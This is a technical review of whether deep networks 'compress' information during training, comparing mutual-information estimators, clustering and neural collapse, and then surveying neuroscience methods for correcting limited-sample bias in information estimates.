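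Chelombiev and colleagues also found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, made ReLU networks compress strongly in the later stages of training. Shwartz-Ziv cites a similar result by Elad and colleagues, who saw compression in a ReLU network on MNIST only when they used weight decay, a closely related penalty. Geiger suggests that such a penalty may switch off many ReLU units, which would have an effect like saturation. Whether ReLU networks compress therefore also depends on how they are trained.

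#### An estimator based on hashing

Noshad and colleagues took up the same MNIST architecture with a new estimator, called EDGE. It first divides each coordinate into intervals of width ε, after a random shift, and then assigns each combination of intervals to one of a limited number of buckets. It does this for both the inputs and the activations. If Nᵢ inputs fall in bucket i, Mⱼ activations fall in bucket j, and Nᵢⱼ of the N samples fall in both, the basic estimate simplifies to

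Σ (Nᵢⱼ/N) log₂ [ N Nᵢⱼ / (Nᵢ Mⱼ) ].

This is a plug-in estimate on bucketed data. EDGE then combines the estimates for several values of ε, with weights that cancel the leading terms of the bias. Its running time is proportional to N, while that of a standard kernel density estimator is proportional to N².

They averaged over 20 initialisations and found some compression in every hidden layer, with both tanh and ReLU activations. They also found it in a second ReLU network and in a convolutional network, a type designed for images. They concluded that compression does occur in ReLU networks and that their method "estimates the exact mutual information with significantly higher accuracy".

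That conclusion goes too far. The proof that EDGE converges assumes that the joint probability of X and T is never more than a fixed multiple of what it would be if they were independent. In a deterministic network with continuous activations, each input has only one possible T, so no such multiple exists and the guarantee does not apply. In such a network, if ε is small enough to give every image its own bucket, the basic estimate is the entropy of the bucketed activations, which is the same kind of quantity as the binned values in the dispute. Noshad and colleagues also trained with Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, whereas Saxe and colleagues used the plain version. The estimator may therefore not be the only reason for the different results.

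Still, EDGE is a reasonable measurement, and it can find compression in ReLU networks of this design. Geiger writes that information planes from different estimators "show different things despite identical axis labelling". The replies refute the general claim that ReLU networks do not compress. They also support Saxe and colleagues' more basic claim that the result depends on choices that are not part of the network.

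### Training without randomness

Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposed cause of compression, the random diffusion of the weights, more directly. They trained the same networks with two methods, one that computed each update from a single random example and one that used the total error over the whole training set, which made the updates free of randomness. The tanh networks compressed strongly with both methods, and the ReLU networks compressed with neither. Because the comparison changes only the noise and keeps the measurement the same, it doesn't depend on whether the bins are the right ones.

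Chelombiev and colleagues also saw compression with Adam, but Adam still used random batches, so that result says little about the role of noise.

The 2017 evidence that diffusion causes compression was that compression began when the mean gradient fell below its fluctuations. Saxe and colleagues found the same drop in ReLU and linear networks that did not compress, including a linear network with one hidden unit, where the information can only rise as the weight grows.

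They explain that the weights start small and all have to grow, so at first the gradients from different examples point in similar directions. Near the minimum of the error, the average gradient is close to zero by definition, but the gradients from individual examples still point in different directions, so the ratio of mean to spread drops. In the one-unit network, it dropped even when each step used the full training set. A low ratio therefore doesn't show that the weights are wandering at random.

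Shwartz-Ziv later found that compression and the switch to diffusion shift together when the batch size changes. That finding also fits this account if the units begin to saturate at about the time the error levels off. Saturation would also explain why training slows down during compression, since a saturated unit passes back a very small gradient. Shwartz-Ziv answers the other criticisms in the thesis section on related work but does not discuss the full-batch result there. Of the three claims about compression, the one about its cause has held up least well. Noise may still strengthen compression in some networks, but these tanh networks compressed without it.

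### Compression and generalisation

Saxe and colleagues used linear networks, whose units pass on their weighted sums unchanged, to separate compression from generalisation. A "teacher" network produced the correct outputs by applying fixed random weights to Gaussian inputs and adding noise as strong as the signal. A "student" network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output then learned from examples of the teacher's inputs and outputs.

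This design allows an exact calculation of the student's error on new inputs, which depends on the distance between its overall weights and the teacher's. The information is also exact once one chooses a noise level. With added noise of variance 1, it is

I(X;T+ε) = ½ Σ log₂(1 + aₖ),

where aₖ is the variance of the hidden activations along the k-th of their independent directions. The sum falls only if the activations shrink along some directions by enough to outweigh their growth along others.

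The student generalised well in one run and overfitted badly in another. The information about the input followed a similar course in both runs and did not fall in either. The paper gives 100 training examples for both runs but attributes the overfitting in the second to having as many examples as inputs, so one of the two numbers may be a misprint. A deeper linear network, with five hidden layers of 50 units, did not compress either.

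For the opposite case, they trained tanh networks on only 30% of the patterns in the 2017 task. These networks overfitted modestly but still compressed. Together with the earlier results, this gives examples of networks that compress and networks that don't, both with and without overfitting.

| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh, most of the patterns | tanh, 30% of the patterns |
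| Did not compress | ReLU, and one linear network | another linear network |

So compression, as these methods measure it, is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. That it is not sufficient weakens the theory less than it seems to, because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already reported compression with overfitting when they trained on 5% of the patterns. That it is not necessary contradicts the 2015 claim that it is. Defenders of that claim could not just reply that the true information may have fallen unnoticed, because in a deterministic network it cannot usefully fall. They would have to name another measure and show that it does better.

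Shwartz-Ziv calls the linear network a "toy example". It is unrealistic in one important way, which Saxe and colleagues acknowledge. Its inputs all have the same variance and are equally likely to matter, whereas in real data the most variable inputs may also be the most relevant. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that compression is necessary, and the ReLU networks provide another, though neither rules out that compression helps in some networks.

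Shwartz-Ziv also cites Chelombiev and colleagues, who found a correlation between accuracy and compression in the last layer but no significant correlation in the hidden layers, which the theory is meant to explain. The last layer gives the network's confidence in each label. As Geiger notes, a more confident network produces fewer distinct patterns there, so its last layer would compress even if the hidden layers discarded no information. The hidden-layer result is not conclusive either, because the compression score compares the final value of I(X;T) with its highest value during training. A layer that compresses early and then climbs to a new high therefore scores zero.

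One more experiment partly supports the original idea. A network that has to ignore some of its inputs should lose information about them, whatever happens to its total information about the input. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear student 30 inputs that affected the teacher's output and 70 that did not. The total did not fall. Information about the 30 relevant inputs rose, while information about the 70 irrelevant ones rose at first and then fell. The fall happened while the network was still fitting the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards.

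Even this fall need not mean that the network removed anything. Suppose a hidden unit receives a·r + b·s, where r is a relevant input, s is an irrelevant one, and both are standard normal. With added noise of variance 1, the information about s is

½ log₂(1 + b²/(a² + 1)).

If b stays at 1 while a grows from 0 to 3, the information about s falls from 0.5 to 0.07 bits because the relevant signal obscures it, although the unit responds to s as before. The total information about both inputs rises from 0.5 to 1.7 bits, so a plot of I(X;T) would show only an increase. Measuring the information about each input separately is more informative, but it requires knowing in advance which inputs are irrelevant. Saxe and colleagues knew this because they had built the task, but there is no list of irrelevant pixels for a photograph.

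## The case that the estimates show how activations cluster

The argument starts from a proof that the true I(X;T) could not have changed. Goldfeld and colleagues accept that the 30 bins of the 2017 experiment were not part of the network, but the activations were, and something must have moved them together into the same bins. They argue that the binned estimate tracks geometric compression, in which activations for different inputs move closer together, whether or not the layer loses any information. Geiger extends this reading to most of the other estimators in use.

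### Why the true value does not fall

If an activation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the estimate is 1 bit with two equal bins and 2 bits with four, and each halving of the bin width adds another bit. In a deterministic network, I(X;T) is the limit of these estimates as the bins shrink, so it is infinite. Squeezing the activations into a range a thousand times narrower lowers the estimate by about 10 bits at any given bin width, but the limit is still infinite.

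This simple argument requires the activations to fill their space, which they cannot do when a layer has more units than the input has numbers. The activations of two units that depend on a single number, for example, only lie along a curve. Amjad and Geiger's proof, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain it, avoids this requirement by using the correlation dimension, which describes how quickly the chance of finding two random points within a distance r of each other falls as r shrinks. Points along a smooth curve have dimension 1 because the chance is proportional to r, while a finite set of points has dimension 0. If the input has a positive dimension, so does every layer at almost every setting of the weights, and I(X;T) is then infinite. The theorem covers tanh, the similar sigmoid function, and leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

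Ordinary ReLU is an exception because it is flat for negative inputs. Amjad and Geiger combine two ReLU units into a function that stays at 0, rises along a ramp, then stays at a higher value. If every possible input lies on one of the flat parts, the output has at most two values and I(X;T) is at most 1 bit. If a continuous range of inputs lies on the ramp, I(X;T) is infinite. As the weights change, I(X;T) jumps between such values rather than falling gradually.

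In practice, researchers often treat their dataset of N inputs as the whole distribution, with probability 1/N for each input. The entropy of X is then log₂ N. Two different inputs x and x′ produce the same weighted sums in the first layer only if W(x − x′) = 0, which almost no weight matrix W satisfies. There are finitely many pairs of inputs, and tanh keeps different sums different, so the same argument applies to every layer. Each activation pattern therefore identifies its input, so I(X;T) = log₂ N and I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) throughout training. A ReLU layer can merge two inputs if it zeroes every unit that distinguishes them, but Geiger expects most networks to keep all the inputs in the dataset distinct.

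The true value is thus known in advance in both cases. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy write that "strictly speaking, there is nothing here to estimate". The estimates still vary during training because, unlike the true I(X;T), they depend on the distances between activations.

Amjad and Geiger consider it a defect that mutual information does not depend on the distance between activations. They describe two networks with identical I(X;T) and I(T;Y). In one, a single threshold on the output separates the classes, while the other interleaves them and needs a more complex rule. Adding noise or binning the activations makes the measure depend on distance, so it can favour the first network.

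### What bins and noise measure instead

Geiger illustrates the effect of binning by plotting the activations of a two-unit layer under a grid, for 512 data points from four equally common classes. If the points are all distinct, the true values are log₂ 512 = 9 bits for I(X;T) and 2 bits for I(T;Y) wherever the points lie, but the binned values depend on how the points are arranged. The second row of the table gives the values for an intermediate case, assuming that each class spreads evenly over four bins.

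| Arrangement of the 512 points | Binned I(X;T) | Binned I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Four tight clusters, each in its own bin | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Four looser clusters, each over four bins | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| All points in one bin | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Every point in its own bin | 9 bits | 2 bits |

Only the last row matches the true values, but it is the least useful, because the estimates are 9 and 2 bits whenever every point has its own bin, even if the classes are thoroughly mixed.

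Doubling the bin width has the same effect on the estimate as halving all the activations. A fall in the estimate may therefore mean that the activations have formed clusters or that they have all shrunk. Geiger links clustering to activation functions like tanh, and shrinking to weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

Adding noise replaces the sharp edges of bins with gradual overlap. Each data point becomes a Gaussian, and the layer becomes a mixture of Gaussians. Suppose two inputs are equally likely and the noise has standard deviation σ. If their activations are 4σ apart, the noisy value carries 0.91 bits of information about which input it came from. This drops to 0.49 bits at 2σ and 0.16 bits at σ. With many inputs, the Gaussians within each class can merge until only information about the class remains. If the classes also overlap, most of that information is lost too.

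### Networks with noise built in

Goldfeld and colleagues also trained networks with independent Gaussian noise added to the output of every hidden unit, during both training and measurement, so later layers never received the exact activations. I(X;T) is then finite, depends on the weights and obeys the data processing inequality. A convolutional network for MNIST averaged 50 validation errors both without noise and with σ = 0.05, 51 with σ = 0.1, 86 with σ = 0.2 and about 2,200 with σ = 0.5. At low noise, the hidden activations also resembled those of the deterministic network.

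Their estimator relies on the identity I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X). To estimate h(T), they run N inputs through the network, stop just before the layer adds its noise, and center a bell curve on each resulting point. This resembles kernel density estimation, except that the width of the curves comes from the network's own noise. To estimate h(T|X), they run each input through many times, so that the noise in earlier layers varies, and average the entropies of the resulting mixtures. They compute these entropies by random sampling.

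For a layer of d units with outputs between −1 and 1 before noise, they prove that the expected error is at most

(8cᵈ + d log(1 + 1/σ²)) / (4√N),

where c is a known constant and N is also the number of repeat runs per input. Quadrupling N halves this bound, but cᵈ grows exponentially with the number of units, and in the worst case every good estimator needs exponentially many samples. To guarantee an error of about a tenth of the range on their plots, they would have needed 4 billion samples. They used 4 million, after checking that more did not change the result.

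#### How information followed clustering

A single tanh unit shows the expected link between clustering and mutual information. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 have one label and the input 3 has the other, and the noise has σ = 0.01. Training starts with a weight of zero, so all four activations coincide and the mutual information is zero. As the weight grows, the activations separate and the information approaches 2 bits. Tanh then pushes the three activations of the first class towards −1, where they merge one after another. The information drops to about 1.5 bits when two have merged and to 0.81 bits when all three have.

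Goldfeld and colleagues found the same pattern in the full network from the 2017 task, with σ = 0.005. In the three-unit layer, the information rose while the activations spread out along a curve and fell once they began to cluster, at around epoch 80. Saturation later drove the activations into opposite corners of the cube of possible values, and the information fell further. This network reached 97% accuracy on test data. They then trained it with a penalty that keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular and of length 1. Most units no longer saturated, no tight clusters formed, and the compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. The network trained with the penalty reached 98% accuracy.

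Clustering did not always require saturation. A linear network compressed as its activations formed several clusters in fewer dimensions, and so did a tiny leaky ReLU network whose starting weights were chosen to show the effect. Ordinary ReLU networks hardly compressed. Many of their activations gathered at zero, but others spread out along the positive axis and offset the loss of information.

The link between clustering and a fall in I(X;T) also depends on the size of the noise. When Goldfeld and colleagues increased the noise in the single tanh unit, the three inputs of the first class were never distinguishable, so there was no information to lose when they clustered. I(X;T) only rose as the classes separated. With more noise in the full tanh network, the activations still clustered, but I(X;T) fell only slightly. Activations can therefore cluster without a large fall in I(X;T), even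 in a network where I(X;T) is finite and well estimated.

#### Back to deterministic networks

To connect these results with the earlier experiments, they also binned the activations of the noisy networks, using bins ten times as wide as σ. The binned values differed from I(X;T) but rose and fell with it. This is good evidence that the 2017 estimates also tracked clustering, since the task and architecture were the same. In the deterministic version, nearly every estimate stayed at 12 bits when the bins were 0.0001 wide. But the estimate for the last hidden layer fell late in training at every bin width they plotted, so the fall does not depend on one particular choice of bins.

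The method worked much less well in wide layers. In a deterministic convolutional network trained on MNIST, even two bins per unit gave nearly all 10,000 images their own pattern, so the estimate stayed near its maximum in every layer throughout training. Yet the distances between activations showed clustering. After one epoch, the two fully connected layers already separated images of the same digit from images of different digits much better than the raw pixels did. When Goldfeld and colleagues binned single units in the first of these layers, most showed compression that did not appear in the estimate for the whole layer.

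### The pattern across twenty studies

Geiger's review compares 20 studies of networks trained to classify. Six reported compression, five did not find it, and nine had mixed results. The table groups the main findings by estimator.

| Estimator | Activation functions | Did the estimated I(X;T) fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bins | tanh, ReLU | Usually with tanh, not with ReLU |
| Bins reset for each layer and epoch | tanh, ReLU | On average with tanh, in some runs with ReLU |
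| Kernel density, fixed noise | tanh, ReLU | With tanh in small networks; with neither in a 200-layer network |
| Nearest neighbours | tanh, ReLU | With tanh, not with ReLU |
| Hashing | tanh, ReLU | With both |
| Entropy of a matrix of similarities | sigmoid, tanh, ReLU | Not with sigmoid in a small convolutional network; with tanh and ReLU in a fully connected one |
| Neural networks trained as estimators | tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU | Only with weight decay in one study; without it in two others, but in different layers |
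| Replica method from statistical physics | Linear units mixed with ReLU or a piecewise-linear tanh | Yes, sometimes after a short rise |
| Entropy of the network's final answer | tanh, sigmoid, ReLU | No |

Neither the activation function nor the estimator predicts the result on its own. Geiger still concludes that most of the estimates reflect the geometry of the activations. With fixed bins this follows from the definition, because the estimate cannot fall unless more points share bins. Kernel density and nearest-neighbour estimates are calculated from distances, so they also respond to clustering. For estimators that are trained networks, Geiger finds the connection unclear. In many of the other cases, the review shows that clustering or shrinking could explain a fall, but does not confirm this by measuring the distances.

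Estimates of I(T;Y) also need care, even though its true value is finite. Geiger discusses a network by Fang, Wang and Yamaguchi that labelled 96.9% of MNIST digits correctly. Fano's inequality, which limits how accurate a guess can be given the information available, implies that the network's layers held at least 3.0 of the 3.3 bits about the label. But the kernel density estimate for the last layer was only about 1 bit, perhaps because the chosen noise was too large.

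### Neural collapse

An extreme form of clustering, called neural collapse, occurs at the end of training. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks that already labelled every training example correctly. In the last hidden layer, the activations for each class shrank towards a single point, the class mean.

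Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connect it to the redundant information in a layer, I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y). This is what T holds about the input beyond the label, and in the cats and dogs example it is 1 bit. They rescale the activations so that the largest has length 1, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If V is the average squared distance between an activation and its class mean, then, in nats,

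I(X;T|Y) ≤ V / (2σ²).

The proof models each input's noisy activation as a Gaussian. The redundant information is the average divergence between these Gaussians and the overall distribution of their class. Replacing that distribution with a single Gaussian of the same width, centered at the class mean, cannot lower the average. Two such Gaussians a distance r apart have a divergence of r²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

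With σ = 0.1, a V of 0.01 limits the redundant information to 0.7 bits, and a V of 0.0001 limits it to 0.007 bits. But with σ = 0.001, a V of 0.0001 allows up to 72 bits, far more than the 13.3 bits needed to identify one of 10,000 images. Like the other estimates, the bound depends on how much noise the analyst adds.

Sakamoto and Sato also explain why the collapse can come late. For a particular class of networks, they prove that the number of training steps sufficient to fit the training data does not depend on the strength of weight decay, λ, while the number sufficient for collapse grows in proportion to 1/λ. Each step in their analysis uses the whole training set, so the delayed second phase occurs without the random diffusion that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed.

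They tested this on MNIST with a ReLU network whose initial weights were eight times larger than usual, a setting known to delay generalisation. With stronger weight decay, V and the estimated redundant information both fell earlier, and test accuracy improved earlier. The estimator first reduced the data to four dimensions, and some of its estimates were negative, though the true quantity cannot be. The direction of the trend is more credible than the values, especially because a different measure of dependence showed the same trend.

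Tight clusters limit the redundant information at a given noise level, but low information does not imply tight clusters, because strong noise also lowers the information. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka and colleagues, 2026), which Geiger co-wrote, compares about 500 trained models with built-in noise. It measures clustering by dividing the spread within classes by the squared distance between class means.

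In one group of models, training penalised redundant information and let the network adjust its own noise. Models with tighter clusters tended to hold more redundant information (the rank correlation between information and spread was −0.75 on training data), the opposite of what one would expect under the clustering view. A second group used Gaussian dropout, which multiplies activations by random numbers. In that group, the correlation between total information and spread was −0.46, but it was positive under some training settings.

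Adilova and colleagues compared finished models that differed in their noise or training, whereas Goldfeld and colleagues followed individual networks with fixed noise over time, so both results can be right. But a low I(X;T) does not show that a network has clustered its inputs unless we also know how the noise compares with the distances between their activations.

### Whether clustering is what the theory needed

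A defender of the compression theory can accept most of this. Tishby and Zaslavsky wanted layers to discard differences between inputs that do not matter for the label, and clustering by class comes close to that. Shwartz-Ziv cites the results of Goldfeld and colleagues as clarifying the geometry of compression. The later decimal places of the exact activations may still identify every input, but a network that performs equally well when noise blurs those decimals does not seem to depend on them. The MNIST networks performed equally well with noise of σ up to 0.1, although they had trained with the noise and could have adapted to it.

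Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, provide some support for this defence. They study tasks in which the input fully determines the label, and stress that their results have nothing to do with infinite information. In such tasks, the curve of best summaries rises in a straight line until T holds exactly the information in the label, then stays flat. Every β above 1 selects the corner between the two parts, which is why the same summary of the eight pictures was best for every such β. When they trained a network with a noisy two-unit layer to optimise the information bottleneck objective on MNIST, the solution at the corner was ten compact clusters, one per digit. Tight class clusters are therefore optimal for a noisy layer under that objective.

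The same analysis also shows that a summary can lie on the curve without grouping inputs in a useful way. For example, a summary that gives the label half the time and a blank otherwise lies on the curve. Kolchinsky and colleagues changed the objective so that it could reach other points on the curve. One solution put the digits 1 and 7 in clusters of their own and the other eight digits together, while other runs grouped the digits differently. If a network labels every example correctly, each of its layers must hold all the label information for those examples. Later layers therefore cannot trade label information for more compression, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had suggested they do. These results hold approximately when the input almost determines the label.

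In their experiment, ordinary training with no penalty on I(X;T) also reached nearly perfect predictions on the training data, but its clusters stayed spread out, so fitting the data did not require tight clustering. The evidence on generalisation is worse for the defence. In the noisy tanh network of Goldfeld and colleagues, the test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing, but it did not rise in the version that formed no tight clusters. Geiger adds that networks designed to be invertible can match the best classifiers, and finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one.

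Clustering on the training data is not sufficient for generalization either. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which more collapse on the training set accompanied worse performance on test data or on a new task. A second theorem by Sakamoto and Sato helps explain this. If two classes both have variance V, and their means lie on the correct sides of the decision boundary, each at distance m from it, the error is at most V/(V + m²). For m = 0.5, reducing V from 0.05 to 0.0025 lowers this limit from 17% to 1%. But V is the variance over all possible inputs, and a network that has memorised its training set can have tight clusters for those examples and scattered activations for new ones.

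Anyone who bases a defence on clustering has to show that activations for new inputs cluster by class, and that this clustering improves predictions. Researchers can check both by measuring distances and errors, without estimating mutual information. Geiger still values the information plane as a summary of a layer's geometry in two numbers per epoch, provided the reader knows which estimator produced them. Goldfeld and colleagues prefer to study clustering itself, and regard binned entropy as a way to track it with little computation.

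## Can a limited sample reveal the information?

Bins or noise make I(X;T) finite, but an analyst still has to estimate it from a limited number of inputs. Neuroscientists faced this problem long before it arose for artificial networks, when they studied how much a neuron's activity reveals about what an animal sees or feels. They present each stimulus many times, record the response on every trial and compute the mutual information between the stimulus, which takes the place of X, and the response, which takes the place of T. A response may be the number of spikes (electrical pulses) that one neuron fires in a short window, or the pattern of which neurons fire. Recordings from mammals usually contain few trials, and Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, warn that the resulting error can be as large as the information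 itself.

### Why the errors do not average out

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If it is tossed twice, the plug-in estimate is 0 bits when the tosses agree and 1 bit when they differ. Each case happens half the time, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. The errors don't cancel because any departure from equal frequencies, in either direction, lowers the estimate.

The same holds for every distribution. Let p be the true probabilities and p̂ the frequencies in N samples. The plug-in entropy splits exactly into two parts:

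−Σ p̂ log₂ p̂ = −Σ p̂ log₂ p − Σ p̂ log₂(p̂/p).

The first part on the right equals the true entropy on average, because p̂ equals p on average. The sum in the second part is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p̂ is from p and is never negative. The plug-in entropy is therefore too low on average.

When N is large, the divergence is close to Σ (p̂ − p)² / (2p ln 2), and the average of (p̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/N. Substituting one into the other leaves Σ (1 − p) / (2N ln 2). If R different responses are possible, the values of 1 − p add up to R − 1, so

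average error of the plug-in entropy ≈ −(R − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

George Miller published this result in 1955, and adding the missing amount back is called the Miller–Madow correction. The correction depends on the number of possible responses but not on their probabilities. For the two coin tosses it gives 0.36 bits instead of the correct 0.5, because two tosses are too few for a large-sample formula to be accurate.

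Information is the difference between two entropies, H(T) − H(T|X), and a limited sample makes both estimates too low. H(T) is estimated from all the trials, but H(T|X) is an average of entropies that are each estimated from one stimulus's trials. With ten stimuli, the error in H(T|X) can be about ten times as large as the error in H(T). Because H(T|X) is subtracted, the information estimate is then too high. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, also explain this without entropies: chance differences between the response frequencies for two stimuli make the stimuli look easier to tell apart than they are.

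If R_s is the number of responses that stimulus s can evoke, combining the two errors gives the Panzeri–Treves formula:

average error of the plug-in information ≈ [Σ_s (R_s − 1) − (R − 1)] / (2N ln 2) bits.

If an experimenter presents ten stimuli 100 times each while recording neurons whose activity is unrelated to them, the true information is zero. Assume each neuron either fires or stays silent, and every pattern can follow every stimulus. Four neurons have 16 possible patterns, so the formula gives (150 − 15) / (2,000 ln 2) = 135/1,386, or 0.10 bits of false information. Six neurons have 64 patterns, which raises the false information to 567/1,386, or 0.41 bits.

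Extra neurons therefore appear to add information even when they carry none. Ince and colleagues point out a similar danger in testing whether the timing of spikes matters. The same number of spikes can occur in many temporal patterns, so a timing code has more possible responses than a count code. This makes the upward error in its information estimate larger, and an experimenter may conclude that timing carries information when it doesn't.

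In a deterministic network, the error in I(X;T) has the opposite sign, so the estimate is too low. Each input produces only one activation pattern, so every R_s is 1 and the formula reduces to −(R − 1) / (2N ln 2). The estimate of I(T;Y), the other axis of the information plane, is usually too high, because inputs with the same label produce many different patterns, just as repeated trials of one stimulus do in a brain.

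### Where the formula stops being valid

The derivation assumes that every response a stimulus can evoke occurs many times in the sample. With eight binary neurons and 100 trials per stimulus, most of the 256 patterns never appear for a given stimulus. With ten neurons, the formula predicts 6.6 bits of false information, although ten stimuli have an entropy of only 3.3 bits. Adding further terms of the expansion, in 1/N² and beyond, doesn't solve the problem. Panzeri and Treves report that these terms are either negligible or, when data are scarce, grow too quickly to be meaningful.

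A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows R_s. Counting only the responses that occurred underestimates it, since more trials would have produced others, while counting every response that any stimulus could evoke overestimates it. Panzeri and Treves used a Bayesian compromise. They assumed a value for R_s, reconstructed the probabilities, and calculated how many different responses the sample should contain. They then adjusted R_s until this number matched the observed one.

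They tested this on simulated neurons with 16 stimuli and 16 response bins, many of them empty for some stimuli. The corrected estimate was close with about 16 trials per stimulus, or one per bin, while the raw estimate needed 256 to be as accurate. A rough assumption about the probabilities is safer here than in a direct Bayesian estimate of the information, because it affects only the correction.

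### Shuffling and extrapolation

An analyst can also estimate the error without a formula, by pairing stimuli with responses at random, computing the plug-in information, and averaging the results over many repetitions. Shuffled data contain no real information, so this average consists entirely of error, and the analyst subtracts it from the original estimate.

This assumes that the real and shuffled data have the same error, which is often false. Suppose that 64 patterns are possible but each of the ten stimuli can evoke only eight of them. With 100 trials per stimulus, the formula gives an error of (70 − 63)/1,386, or 0.005 bits. After shuffling, any pattern can follow any stimulus, and the error is 0.41 bits. Subtracting it would remove 0.4 bits of real information. Network activations that cluster by class have this structure, so subtracting the value from shuffled labels can make the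 estimate of I(T;Y) too low.

The method fails for I(X;T) if each input occurs only once. The plug-in estimate then equals H(T) however the N inputs are paired with the N activation patterns, so the subtraction always leaves zero.

Strong, Koberle and colleagues (1998), in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, extrapolated from the available data to an unlimited amount instead. In a common version of their procedure, the analyst computes the information from all N trials, from each half of them and from each quarter, then averages the two halves and the four quarters. If the error has the form a/N + b/N², the three values determine the answer:

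I = (8 I_N − 6 I_N/2 + I_N/4) / 3,

where the subscripts give the number of trials. For the four uninformative neurons, the formula predicts values of 0.097, 0.195 and 0.390 bits, which combine to zero. The procedure doesn't require anyone to count possible responses, but it does assume that the sample is large enough for the error to follow this curve.

Strong and colleagues recorded from H1, a neuron in the fly's visual system that responds to horizontal motion. They divided the recording into 3-millisecond steps and treated each sequence of steps as a word. For 30-millisecond words, the correction for limited data was below 0.001. Words of 100 milliseconds had about 200,000 common forms, and observing each of them many times would have required far more than three hours of recording. The extrapolation became unreliable at about this word length.

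They identified where the extrapolation failed with a separate check, based on how often two randomly chosen words match. If the probability of a match is P, the entropy is at least −log₂ P. Estimating P requires only counting matching pairs, so it is less sensitive to a small sample. A plug-in entropy below this bound must be wrong, and the plug-in estimate fell below it at about the same word length at which the extrapolation failed. From the shorter words, they estimated that H1 transmits about 78 bits per second, half the entropy of its spikes.

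Counting matches can also detect much larger entropies than the plug-in method can. A sample of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs, so if all words are equally likely, the sample will contain one match on average when the entropy is about 19 bits. The plug-in estimate from the same sample cannot exceed 10 bits. The bound from counting matches is much looser when some words are far more common than others.

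#### Recent improvements

Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, modified both methods. They simulated place cells, which are neurons that fire when a mouse is in a particular location, and measured how much information each spike carried about the mouse's position. Information per spike differs slightly from mutual information, but estimates of it have the same upward error.

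Their scaled version of shuffling compares how quickly the real and shuffled estimates fall as the amount of data grows. If doubling the data lowers the real estimate by 0.2 bits and the shuffled one by 0.3 bits, they assume the real error is two thirds of the shuffled error and subtract only that much. For extrapolation, they replace the curve a + b/t + c/t², where t is the length of the recording, with a + b/(1 + ct), because the first curve goes to infinity as t approaches zero, which a real estimate cannot do.

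| Correction | Average error, bits per spike |
|---|---|
| None | +0.26 |
| Shuffle subtraction | −0.21 |
| Standard extrapolation | +0.18 |
| Scaled shuffle subtraction | −0.04 |
| Bounded extrapolation | −0.05 |

The errors for individual neurons still varied by almost 0.3 bits around these averages, about as much as the uncorrected estimate varied from one simulation to another. The new methods remove most of the systematic error but not the random error. Sheintuch and colleagues also tested them on real recordings. They joined six 20-minute sessions of the same neurons into a two-hour recording. With only 20 minutes of that data, both methods came close to the two-hour value.

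Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, studied pairs of neurons. A limited sample inflates the estimate of the information two neurons carry together more than the estimate for each alone, which can make the neurons falsely appear to cooperate. With enough trials, the estimates were usually slightly too high after extrapolation and slightly too low after shuffle subtraction, so computing both gives a rough range for the true value. Lorenz and colleagues also combined the two corrections, using weights fitted to simulated data. With 512 trials, the combined correction remained accurate for up to six bins per neuron, compared with two bins without correction.

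#### Shuffling within a stimulus

Montemurro, Senatore and Panzeri (2007), in *Tight data-robust bounds to mutual information combining shuffling and model selection techniques*, use shuffling differently. They keep each response with its own stimulus but shuffle the trials separately for each neuron, so a shuffled pattern may combine one neuron's response on trial 5 with another's on trial 12. This removes any correlation between the neurons for a given stimulus.

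There are two ways to find the entropy of such uncorrelated patterns. One can count the shuffled patterns, which gives H_sh, or calculate their probabilities from each neuron's separate frequencies, which gives H_ind. The second method has much less error because it never has to count whole patterns. The information estimate is then

I_sh = H(T) − H_ind(T|X) + H_sh(T|X) − H(T|X).

With unlimited data, H_sh equals H_ind, leaving the ordinary formula. With limited data, H_sh and H(T|X) are too low by similar amounts, so most of their errors cancel. The cancellation works best when the neurons are only weakly correlated. It does not improve the estimate of I(X;T) in a deterministic network, because all three conditional entropies are zero and the error is in H(T).

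### Priors, bounds and what no estimator can do

A Bayesian analyst starts by choosing a prior, which is how plausible they consider each possible distribution before seeing any data. Treating all distributions as equally plausible, a natural choice, largely fixes the entropy estimate in advance. With 1,024 possible responses, nearly all distributions under that prior have an entropy within a few hundredths of a bit of 9.4, so a small sample will barely change the estimate, however the neurons respond.

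Ilya Nemenman, Fariel Shafee and William Bialek addressed this by mixing many priors, weighted so that every entropy value is about equally plausible before seeing the data. The analyst supplies the number of possible responses and how often each occurred, then computes the average entropy under the updated mixture. This takes more computation than the other methods, but it doesn't require every possible response to occur many times. In *Entropy and information in neural spike trains* (2003), Nemenman, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck found that the method worked well on synthetic data and real spike trains, even with very small samples. The estimate can still be misleading when the real distribution is unlike those the prior favours, for example when it has a long tail of rare responses.

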